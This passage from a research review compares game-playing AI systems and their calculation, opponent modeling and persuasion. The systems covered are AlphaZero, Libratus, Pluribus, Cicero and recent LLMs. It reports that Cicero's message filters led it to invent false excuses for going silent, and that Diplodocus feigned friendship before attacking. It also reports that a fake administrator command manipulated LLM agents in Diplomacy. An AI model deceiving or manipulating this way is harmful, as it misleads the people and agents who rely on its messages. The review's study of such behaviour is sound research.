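In a separate experiment, three models wrote programs that specified how to play 20 of the games. Models then played against these programs, sometimes with a full description of the program in the prompt, which supplied the missing knowledge. On the same deals, models scored 0.72 chips more per game with the description than without it (interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, the researchers could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. In the table below, 0 is the worst response and 1 is the best. Values just above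 1 reflect sampling error.

| Model | Program hidden | Program disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not played | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | not played | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The description told players exactly what the opponent would do, so the experiment tested whether they could find a best response to a supplied belief. Every model except Llama did this almost perfectly. Gemma, which had middling results in the tournament, did about as well as the leaders. The experiment did not test whether models can form such a belief themselves, or whether they would then act on it (the belief-action gap).

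GPT-6 Astra came first in the tournament overall, but its strength was −0.95 in a three-card game (jack, queen and king) whose rules reveal who holds the queen. Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out an equilibrium for this game. In it, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, so the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. In practice, players who bet almost always held the king. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right against opponents who never bluff. Astra bluffed against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff.

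Both models had done the mathematics, so the difference came from their assumptions about their opponents. Astra could have learned over repeated deals that Llama always calls, but it had no evidence of this in a single deal.

Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model rate the players' written reasoning for 9,778 moves. It scored from 0 to 3 how far the reasoning considered the opponent, the player's own hidden cards and future play. On opponent modeling, a 0 meant that the player ignored the opponent, and a 3 meant that it anticipated what the opponent would expect it to do.

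Each extra point for reasoning about hidden cards was associated with 1.15 more chips in games where those cards matter most than in other games. Each extra point for planning was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with high temporal contingency than in other games. The researchers found no such difference for reasoning about the opponent. Repeating the analysis with four different models as raters gave the same pattern.

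They concluded that reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off" in single deals. This fairly describes the tournament but should not be extended to games in which players meet repeatedly, because single deals test a player's starting assumptions about opponents and leave out most of the updating that opponent modeling involves.

### Whether the negotiation tested persuasion

Persuasion would be most likely to matter in the negotiation game. The contract covered four issues, each side had private values, and the rules allowed "cheap talk", the game-theory term for non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The paper does not specify whether players wrote these messages freely or chose them from a menu. It also reports no comparison between play with and without messages, so the results can't show whether players persuaded each other.

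Calculation could explain much of these results. Stronger models earned more for themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their earnings and the original ranking. Some players accepted contracts worth less to them than no deal, and all but one of these players were among the five weaker models. Avoiding such contracts requires working out what an offer is worth, which a player can do without influencing the other side.

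Werewolf on Game Arena involves free conversation, so the success of the two Gemini models there is somewhat better evidence that players who calculate well also persuade well. But a villager can also help their side win by noticing that another player's votes contradict her statements, and a win rate doesn't separate that skill from the ability to convince others.

### Whether training on one game improves others

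Correlations between games can't show whether improving one ability would improve the rest. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models through self-play, in which a model learns by playing against copies of itself. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation.

Training on just one of these games, Kuhn poker, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge from 34.0% to 43.4%. Training on all three raised it to 44.5%. The single-ability view predicts such gains, since the games contained no mathematics problems. But Qwen3-4B-Base had not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and two models with further training gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points from the three games. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from learning to set out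 an answer properly.

Liu and colleagues also trained specialists on one game each and tested them in all three. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base before training | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% |
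| Negotiation specialist | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Trained on all three | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |

Each specialist was the best of the three at its own game. On average, training raised a model's win rate by 30 percentage points in the game it practiced and by 8 points in the other two. If strategic skill were a single general ability, the gains would have been more even across the games.

Even the 8 points may overstate how much strategic skill carried over. Before training, the model did worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and poker, so it could have improved at both just by making fewer elementary errors. The tic-tac-toe and negotiation specialists still did worse than random play in poker after training.

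## The view that strategic skill is built from separate parts

Some programs beat the best human players even though the programs lack at least one of the three abilities. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, can't tell one opponent from another. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals without adjusting to how any of them played. If calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion were a single ability, engineers probably couldn't have built a superhuman version of one without the others. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, also seems to support this view, because its makers added the missing abilities one by one.

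### Champions without an opponent model

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search program follows those moves and the replies to them, spending most of its time on the lines that look best for whichever side is to move. The same network supplies the moves for both sides, so the search predicts that the opponent will reply as AlphaZero would. During training, AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

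Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement of its Diplomacy program, says that earlier champion programs in chess, Go and poker learned by playing millions of games against copies of themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some in favor of its own.

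Like minimax, such a program has no opponent model, so in the same position it would choose in the same way against a beginner as against a champion. It doesn't need to distinguish between them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that some self-play methods are certain to approach an unbeatable strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power.

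Poker looked like a harder case, because players hide their cards and pride themselves on reading people. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, approximates equilibrium play. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains that Libratus first solves a simplified version of the game. The solution, called the blueprint, is detailed for the early betting rounds and rough for the later ones. When a hand reaches a later round, Libratus works out a finer strategy for the rest of it.

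A third component did study the opponents, but only to improve Libratus's own play. It used their bet sizes to find gaps in Libratus's blueprint and computed new strategies to fill them. In an account from Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm says that game-playing programs typically look for mistakes in the opponent's strategy and exploit them.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that every evening the researchers gave the professionals a log of all the cards Libratus had held. Players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's cards. The log was ideal for building a model of Libratus, but the professionals still lost, probably because a strategy close to equilibrium leaves little to exploit.

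Libratus's equilibrium calculation also produced bets that could look like psychological tactics. With $100 in the pot, where a human would usually bet between $25 and $100, it sometimes bet around $10,000, and Brown remembers professionals agonizing for five minutes over whether it was bluffing. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong system will exploit patterns in human expectations, but Libratus didn't need any information about those expectations to make these bets, and the professionals' discomfort was a side effect.

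Pluribus extended this approach to six players. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it computed a blueprint by playing six copies of itself against one another, then looked a few moves ahead during play. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, say that it never adapts to its opponents' observed tendencies, and that outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with humans. According to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, a professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 0.032 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand).

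In six-player poker, equilibrium play no longer guarantees anything, so the only evidence for Pluribus's strategy is that it won. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may be enough in multiplayer poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate.

### What an opponent model adds in poker

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, call equilibrium play pessimistic because it is designed for a perfect opponent. Their poker program starts with 1,000 strategies that the opponent might be using. After each hand, it multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability of the opponent's actions under that strategy.

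Suppose the program considers it equally likely that its opponent is a bold player, who bets half the time with a weak card, or a timid player, who does so a tenth of the time. If the opponent bets and turns out to have a weak card, the probability that the opponent is bold rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. A second such hand raises it to 96%. If somebody folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program has to add up the probabilities for every card the opponent might have held.

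Southey and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. In 200-hand matches, the program won more than an equilibrium player did against the same opponents. But the researchers had drawn these opponents from the range of strategies the program was designed to face, which they acknowledge is the best possible scenario for it. They also assumed that opponents never change strategy. In full Texas hold'em, the program did only slightly better than an older one that relied on counting past actions.

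The older program's opponent model could wrongly predict that the opponent always had a winning hand. The program then folded most of the time, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the prediction. Folding was the right response to that prediction, so the fault was in the opponent model, not the calculation.

A wrong model can also cost a player money directly. The usual measure of this risk is exploitability, the amount a perfectly prepared adversary would win beyond the value of the game. Equilibrium play has an exploitability of 0. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off between gain and exploitability in Leduc hold'em. They used the restricted response described earlier, which is designed for an opponent who follows the model with probability p. Against one opponent who strayed from equilibrium in many small ways, setting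 p to 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

Li and Huang's program keeps the opponent model separate from the safety check. It waits until the opponent's departures from equilibrium are statistically clear, then builds a cautious model of them and prepares a response. Without using the model, it then computes how much the worst possible opponent could win against this response, and plays the response only if that amount is within a fixed limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't expose it to large expected losses. With the same model and the same p, switching at random between equilibrium play and the best response gave an exploitability of 2.04 instead of 0.15.

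In these poker programs, the opponent model is a separate part that an engineer can remove. The program then falls back on equilibrium play, so calculation can work without opponent modeling. The programs don't show the reverse, because turning a belief about the opponent into a move takes some calculation.

### How Cicero works

Diplomacy does not fit the theory behind AlphaZero and Libratus. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins. Units can support other players' units as well as their own side's, so players need allies. Bakhtin and colleagues report that one self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly against several humans, even without talking, because it had learned to play in a way that potential human allies did not expect.

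Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. An imitation model trained on human games estimates how a human would act, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is easy to fool. In Meta's example, a player writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games such a message usually follows a real agreement, so a pure imitator might move out of Paris even if that is a blunder.

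To correct for this, Cicero uses an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high payoff but also tends to act as the imitation model predicts. Each player's policy π (a probability for every possible set of orders) maximizes

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

where u(π) is the expected payoff given what the others do, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets how much the departure matters. If the other players' policies are fixed, the probability of an action a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

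Suppose the imitation model gives an ally an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking would be worth 0.2 more to the ally. The predicted chance of an attack rises to only 23% with λ at 1, but to 65% with λ at 0.1. Each player's best choice depends on the others' choices, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. Conversations are private, so Cicero also makes a separate prediction for each player, based on its conversation with that player.

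Cicero then chooses its own orders by finding those with the highest expected value given its predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fit what it has already said.

Third, Cicero chooses an intent for each message, which consists of planned orders for itself and for the recipient. For itself, it uses the orders it actually plans to play. For the recipient, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient is reasonably likely to give.

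A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes several candidate messages that fit the intent. It learned from 12.9 million messages sent in human games, and the researchers had automatically labeled each message with the orders it implied. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model might write a request for support there.

Finally, filters discard bad candidate messages. Some catch nonsense (83% of it in a small test), and others catch messages that contradict the intent. Another estimates how everyone would act after each message and rejects messages that would make Cicero's plan less valuable, such as one that warns a victim of an attack. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

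Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

### How much Cicero's talking contributed

A high score isn't enough to tell whether Cicero won by planning or by persuading. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in 24 further games, with two to four humans in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, or 83% (the paper prints 84%). Copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than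 humans did in all seven countries, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation, and took Cicero's from its internal records. Persuasion succeeded if a player suggested an action and the recipient then took it without having planned to. To measure deception, they asked the humans to mark their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies. They also trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation, so that they could detect broken commitments by comparing players' promises with their actions.

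| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The persuasion figures are fairly trustworthy, since experts checked a sample of the cases the program flagged and confirmed 81% of them. They confirmed only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged, so the small differences in that column mean little.

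Cicero was thus better than the humans at winning but worse at persuading humans. This kind of crossover makes a double dissociation convincing, and this one is the best single piece of evidence for separate parts. Cicero's design is a plausible cause. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, and did not model how talking might build a relationship over a whole game.

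Part of the difference may be due to the audience, though, because a distrusted player will persuade fewer people even if her messages are just as good. These players knew that a program was taking part, and by the end of a game they were good at picking it out. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although Cicero was, if anything, more reliable.

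The humans also lied to Cicero more than to each other, but Wongkamjan and colleagues overstate the difference. The humans marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to each other as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a ratio of less than three.

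Cicero's messages were sometimes less honest than the broken-commitment figures suggest. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on what happened when it planned something another player would dislike. The language model wrote honest messages about the plan, but the filters rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time. Human players say this after a silence, so the language model had probably picked it up from them. The excuse worked well the first time, and the other player often kept cooperating. No component was designed to invent excuses, so this deception came from the way the components interacted.

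### The games with restricted messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needs to talk. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero, four of them silent and three able to send messages. In a third of the games these three wrote normally, in another third only their messages about game actions were delivered, and in the rest the researchers replaced each message with a random one from an old game.

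The type of message made little difference. Sending only messages about game actions added 0.2 supply centers compared with sending random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a summary from one researcher's university, concludes that negotiation plays little part in Cicero's success.

That conclusion goes too far, because no humans took part in these games. Copies of Cicero were the hardest to persuade in the table above, and they already play alike, so they may have little to gain from talking to each other. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with humans, and only that version could show whether Cicero's messages helped it beat people.

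Among humans, negotiation and success in Diplomacy are correlated. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games. All eight were associated with gaining supply centers in the same game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and they don't show that talking caused the gains, since players who are already doing well may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them.

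### General language models at the same game

Cicero needed a planner because language models in 2022 could not play Diplomacy well by themselves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models from 2025 that had no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a weak model. The tested model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centers it held and how early it won.

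The two strongest models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. When players could negotiate, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). When Duffy and colleagues banned messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The other players also rated their relationship with o3 more favorably than the one with Kimi-K2. So o3 seemed better at tactics and better liked, but it barely outscored Kimi-K2 when players could negotiate. The researchers suggest that good relationships made o3 less likely to take territory from players it was on good terms with.

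If so, strength in one part can interfere with another, and a player's skill is not simply the sum of the parts. But the evidence is weak. Judging by the p-values, the lead of 0.65 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the two leads do not differ significantly.

Tactics alone could change results a great deal. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that urged it to attack. In a similar test, such instructions cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place from 58.9% to 24.1%.

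Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately. In their setup, all six other players, each run by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations, using a method prescribed by the researchers. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy almost never worked. Lies succeeded in 11% of cases, and sincere apologies also did better than the appeals. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, which succeeded in 31% of cases. This method exploits a weakness in how language models follow instructions and has little to do with changing anyone's mind.

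Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 persuaded best, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success without the fake command. GPT-4.1-mini was also the smallest of the three, so its weak result would fit with persuasion being part of a general ability too. The persuasion test did not include o3 or Kimi-K2, so it can't show whether the best tacticians are also the best persuaders.

### Separate modules and single networks

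Libratus and Cicero show that engineers can build calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion as separate parts, but that doesn't show that a language model which learned all three in one training process keeps them separate.

Even Cicero's parts are not fully separate, because its planner relies on predictions that depend on the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England peace. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, the board is the same, but Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% confidence and keeps its forces in place.

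The language model in turn depends on the planner, so removing the planner would also make Cicero's messages worse. Experts judged unfiltered messages that the model wrote in 126 situations. They rated 37% as high quality when the model was given the planned orders, 29% when it was given only the game state and the conversation, and 21% when it was given only the conversation.

Removing the language model would not remove all communication either, because a player's orders can also change what an opponent believes. Meta's Diplodocus has no dialogue component and plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra describes a game in which Diplodocus, as Italy, invaded his territory and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship, so he began to cooperate and lowered his guard. Diplodocus immediately launched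 a crippling attack.

A single network that learns to play and negotiate at the same time is a better test case. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, Qwen3-235B, to write both the messages and the orders in full Diplomacy. The model received 1 point for each supply center gained and 0.02 for each message sent during the movement phases, so almost all the reward came from results on the board.

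Both the reasoning and the talk of the language model playing the game changed during training. Another language model got better at telling early samples of play from late ones when it knew to look at either how often the player corrected its own reasoning or how often it questioned others for strategic information. This could mean that one ability was developing, or two side by side. Yan and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they studied the transcripts and not the inside of the trained network. To find out, researchers would have to switch off parts of such a network, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did for theory of mind, and see whether its orders and messages get worse together.

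## The view that the parts can be judged only in use

The first two views disagree about how many abilities strategic skill contains, but on both, an accurate model of the opponent is a strength in itself. On the third view, a belief about another player has no strategic value until it changes what the believer does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that correctly predicts rock every time but picks its own moves at random earns the same as it would without predicting. A score for its predictions therefore measures something that may never affect the result.

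Riemer and colleagues think the distinction between predicting an opponent's move and acting on that prediction matters more for language models than for people. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who expects her opponent to play rock will use that expectation when she chooses her own move, so they can learn something about her behavior by testing her predictions. Language models often reason inconsistently from one question to the next, so a model that predicts the opponent correctly may still choose a bad move.

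### Measuring prediction and adaptation

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by comparing a model's predictions with what the partner does. Their definition also covers predictions of beliefs, intentions or emotions, but in their experiments they count only correctly predicted moves.

For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is how much less the player earns than it could have earned against this particular partner:

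regret = sum over all rounds of (r\* − r)

Here r is the player's reward in a round, and r\* is the reward the best possible strategy against that partner would earn in that round. For example, equilibrium play has a regret of 1 per round against someone who always plays rock.

Language models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, so preparing for a perfect adversary wastes opportunities. Some game theorists would object that equilibrium play is the right choice because nobody can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept this for a closed system of AI agents that all play optimally.

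They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions. If that player's regret is low and the model's actual regret is high, the predictions were good enough and the model failed to use them.

### Models that predicted well and played badly

In the main experiments, a model played 100 rounds against a partner who made the same move every time. The games were rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. The table shows some of the results. Payoffs in the last two games go as high as 10, so their regrets are not comparable with those for rock-paper-scissors.

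| Player and game | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat, rock-paper-scissors | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, rock-paper-scissors | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2, rock-paper-scissors | 91.1% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, rock-paper-scissors | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
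| Simple learning program, rock-paper-scissors | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Battle of the Sexes | 97.3% | 0.22 | 2.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prisoner's dilemma | 97.8% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's next move correctly nine times in ten but played little better than chance. However, the prediction scores for Llama-2 and Mixtral may overstate how well they model a partner. For these scores, each model completed a log of the game that stopped just before the partner's next move. After dozens of identical entries, a program can complete such a log without modeling the partner. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral for its prediction as an ordinary question, its accuracy in rock-paper-scissors fell to 59.6%. When it reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, the level of random guessing.

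Another experiment avoids this problem. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B Instruct its partner's actual next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt included a reminder to maximize its score. Removing the payoff table from the prompt with the reminder lowered regret to 0.10. The model was probably repeating moves that had won before, and the table only interfered with this.

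These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones mostly don't fail at this step. In 2026, Shadarevian and colleagues gave five models a full description of an opponent, and all but the oldest, Llama 3.3 70B, found nearly the best response. The gap was already small for Mistral Large 2 in rock-paper-scissors, but not in Battle of the Sexes, where its regret was 1.96 and would have been 0.58 if it had followed its own predictions.

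The DeepSeek model is unusual in that it played far better than it predicted its partner's moves. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other. The model's success was also narrow. Against a partner who always played the move that beats the model's previous one, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple learning program.

That program is a problem for the third view. It learns which of its own moves have succeeded after each combination of moves, and it chooses without using any prediction about the partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the capability by the problem it solves, not by how the player solves it. Under the definitions used here, however, a player can have excellent functional theory of mind without doing any opponent modeling, so low regret is evidence only that its play suited the partner.

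### Reading a partner correctly in richer games

Suppose a guesser in Codenames correctly estimates a 60% chance that her teammate's clue refers to a certain word. If the word belongs to the other team, guessing it will lose her team the game. If she passes, she can try again next turn with a better clue. She guesses anyway and loses. She read her teammate as well as the evidence allowed, but she weighed the risk badly.

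Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five colored stacks in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own and learns about hers from a limited supply of hints. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card. Riemer and colleagues would measure literal theory of mind by the beliefs a player forms about her own cards from her teammates' hints. They would measure functional theory of mind by how far the team falls short of its best possible score.

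In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models each play Hanabi with copies of itself. In one setting, the game software listed everything each player could deduce from the hints so far. The best models still averaged 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced humans score about 18 to 23. In a small test on one deal, removing the deductions from a similar prompt raised Grok-3-mini's average score from 14.5 to 15.4.

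Correct information was therefore not enough for good play, but it did help. Four of the strongest models scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower when they had to keep track of the deductions themselves. The list covered only which cards were possible, not what a teammate meant by a hint, so some of the shortfall may come from misreading teammates rather than from failing to act on correct beliefs.

When two identical players predict each other's choices, acting on the predictions can make them false. Suppose two copies of a model need to pick up different balls. Each predicts that the other will take the blue one, so both reach for the red one and collide. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, built a game like this with eight targets and ten steps, in which two agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. The agents must choose different targets in one version and the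 same target in the other.

Copies of Qwen3.5-35B predicted each other with over 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same target, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones. Instructions to predict the other agent raised success from 41% to 73% in the different-target version and lowered it from 97% to 87% in the same-target version. The agents did best when, instead of predicting each other, they followed instructions to work out a division of labor from the task and their labels (Leader and Follower), succeeding at least 99% of the time in both versions.

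### How accurate a belief has to be

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, ask when a player should act on a belief at all, if it could instead fall back on a safe default that requires no belief. Suppose that acting on a correct belief gains 1 compared with the default, and acting on a wrong one loses l. A player whose beliefs are right with probability a can expect to gain

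a − (1 − a) × l

This is positive only if a is greater than l/(1 + l). If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains (l = 1), the player must be right more than 50% of the time. If it loses three times as much (l = 3), the player must be right more than 75% of the time. A player who is right 70% of the time should act in the first case and stick to the default in the second, although its beliefs are equally accurate in both. No accuracy score is high enough in general, because the threshold depends on the game.

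Beaumaster and Schrater checked this by planting errors in a program's beliefs and finding the accuracy above which acting on those beliefs beat the default. In Hanabi, the threshold was 62% when the team had five lives and 85% when it had one. In a task-assignment game, where a program directs twelve workers who each follow one of ten hidden rules, the threshold rose from 65.5% to 77.9% as the penalty for a bad assignment increased. By the formula, a wrong action in that game lost between 1.9 and 3.5 times as much as a right one gained.

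The kind of error also matters. In a foraging game where agents must combine their strength to collect food, underestimating a teammate only made the program send more helpers than it needed. The threshold for those errors stayed at 69.7% no matter how large the penalty for a failed attempt was.

### When several beliefs are wrong together

In a team, the effect of one player's errors also depends on whether teammates make the same ones. Suppose two teammates each hold a belief about a third player, and each belief is wrong 20% of the time. In one game, either teammate can save a card, so the team loses it only if both are wrong. This happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

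In another game, one wrong belief is enough to lose the card. The chance of losing it is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% if the errors are independent, but only 20% if they are shared. Shared errors, which hurt in the first game, therefore help in this one, even though accuracy is 80% in both.

Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this. Suppose acting helps when every belief is right and hurts when every belief is wrong, and the effect of one wrong belief depends on which others are wrong. Then two systems can have the same accuracy on every belief, yet one helps the team and the other harms it. They found such a pair in Hanabi with five lives, where at 65% accuracy a team with independent errors did better than the default and a team with shared errors did worse.

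### Recent models in Hanabi and task assignment

To test language models, Beaumaster and Schrater gave each Hanabi player one of two secret conventions. In one, a color hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep these"; the other reverses these meanings. Models read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred everyone's convention. A program then played using these beliefs, so the experiment did not test whether the models would have acted on them.

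The table covers teammates about whom the models had some evidence. Each teammate had three observers, all copies of the same model.

| Model | Accuracy of one copy | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
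| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% |

Individual errors fell by almost two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, but joint failures fell by less than half. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other copies made the same mistake 78% of the time, so three copies were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers. Mixing four Claude models reduced joint failures to 7.5%, even though the mixed team was less accurate than Opus.

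Accuracy can be misleading, as Sonnet 5.5's results show. Its accuracy over all Hanabi teammates was 78.7%, above the threshold for independent errors when the team had two lives, yet a team of its copies did worse than the default. In task assignment, it identified only 49.6% of the workers' rules, well below the threshold, but acting on its beliefs still achieved 22% to 32% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would have brought, and only 1% of its mistakes were of the harmful kind.

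Beaumaster and Schrater preregistered 73 predictions, recording them before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. One that failed was that shared errors would help in Hanabi with a single life, where any misreading can end the game. They expected this because such errors affect fewer teammates, but the loss of backup canceled out the benefit. The basic arithmetic of shared errors is not in doubt, but it is hard to predict whether they will help or hurt in a game that combines both kinds of loss.

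### The case for separate scores

People who favor separate scores can accept all of this and still object that a poor result in play doesn't reveal its cause. As in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the player may have misread the opponent and need better inference, or read the opponent correctly but chosen badly and need better calculation.

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of "unit tests" from software engineering, where programmers test each part of a program separately. They took 66 situations from Hanabi and three other cooperative games and wrote three questions about each: one about the state of the game, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next move. GPT-4-turbo answered over 80% of the questions about the state of the game correctly and also did well on those about the partner, but no model reached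 40% on those about the next move. These models are old, but asking about each part separately showed that their main weakness was choosing a move, which a final score could not have shown.

They also tested the GPT-4-turbo agent in Hanabi with parts removed. It averaged 13.3 points when it first interpreted its partner's actions and then double-checked its chosen move, 10.3 without the interpretation step, and 4.3 without either step. Interpreting the partner's actions helped here, but much of the agent's success came from catching its own blunders.

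Later work has kept both kinds of measurement. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separates failures to form a belief from failures to act on one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats updating beliefs and learning to respond to them as two capabilities, and proves that under certain conditions agents with both eventually reach equilibrium play in infinitely repeated games. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on conversations, has one set of tasks for inferring mental states and another for using them to forecast what happens next.

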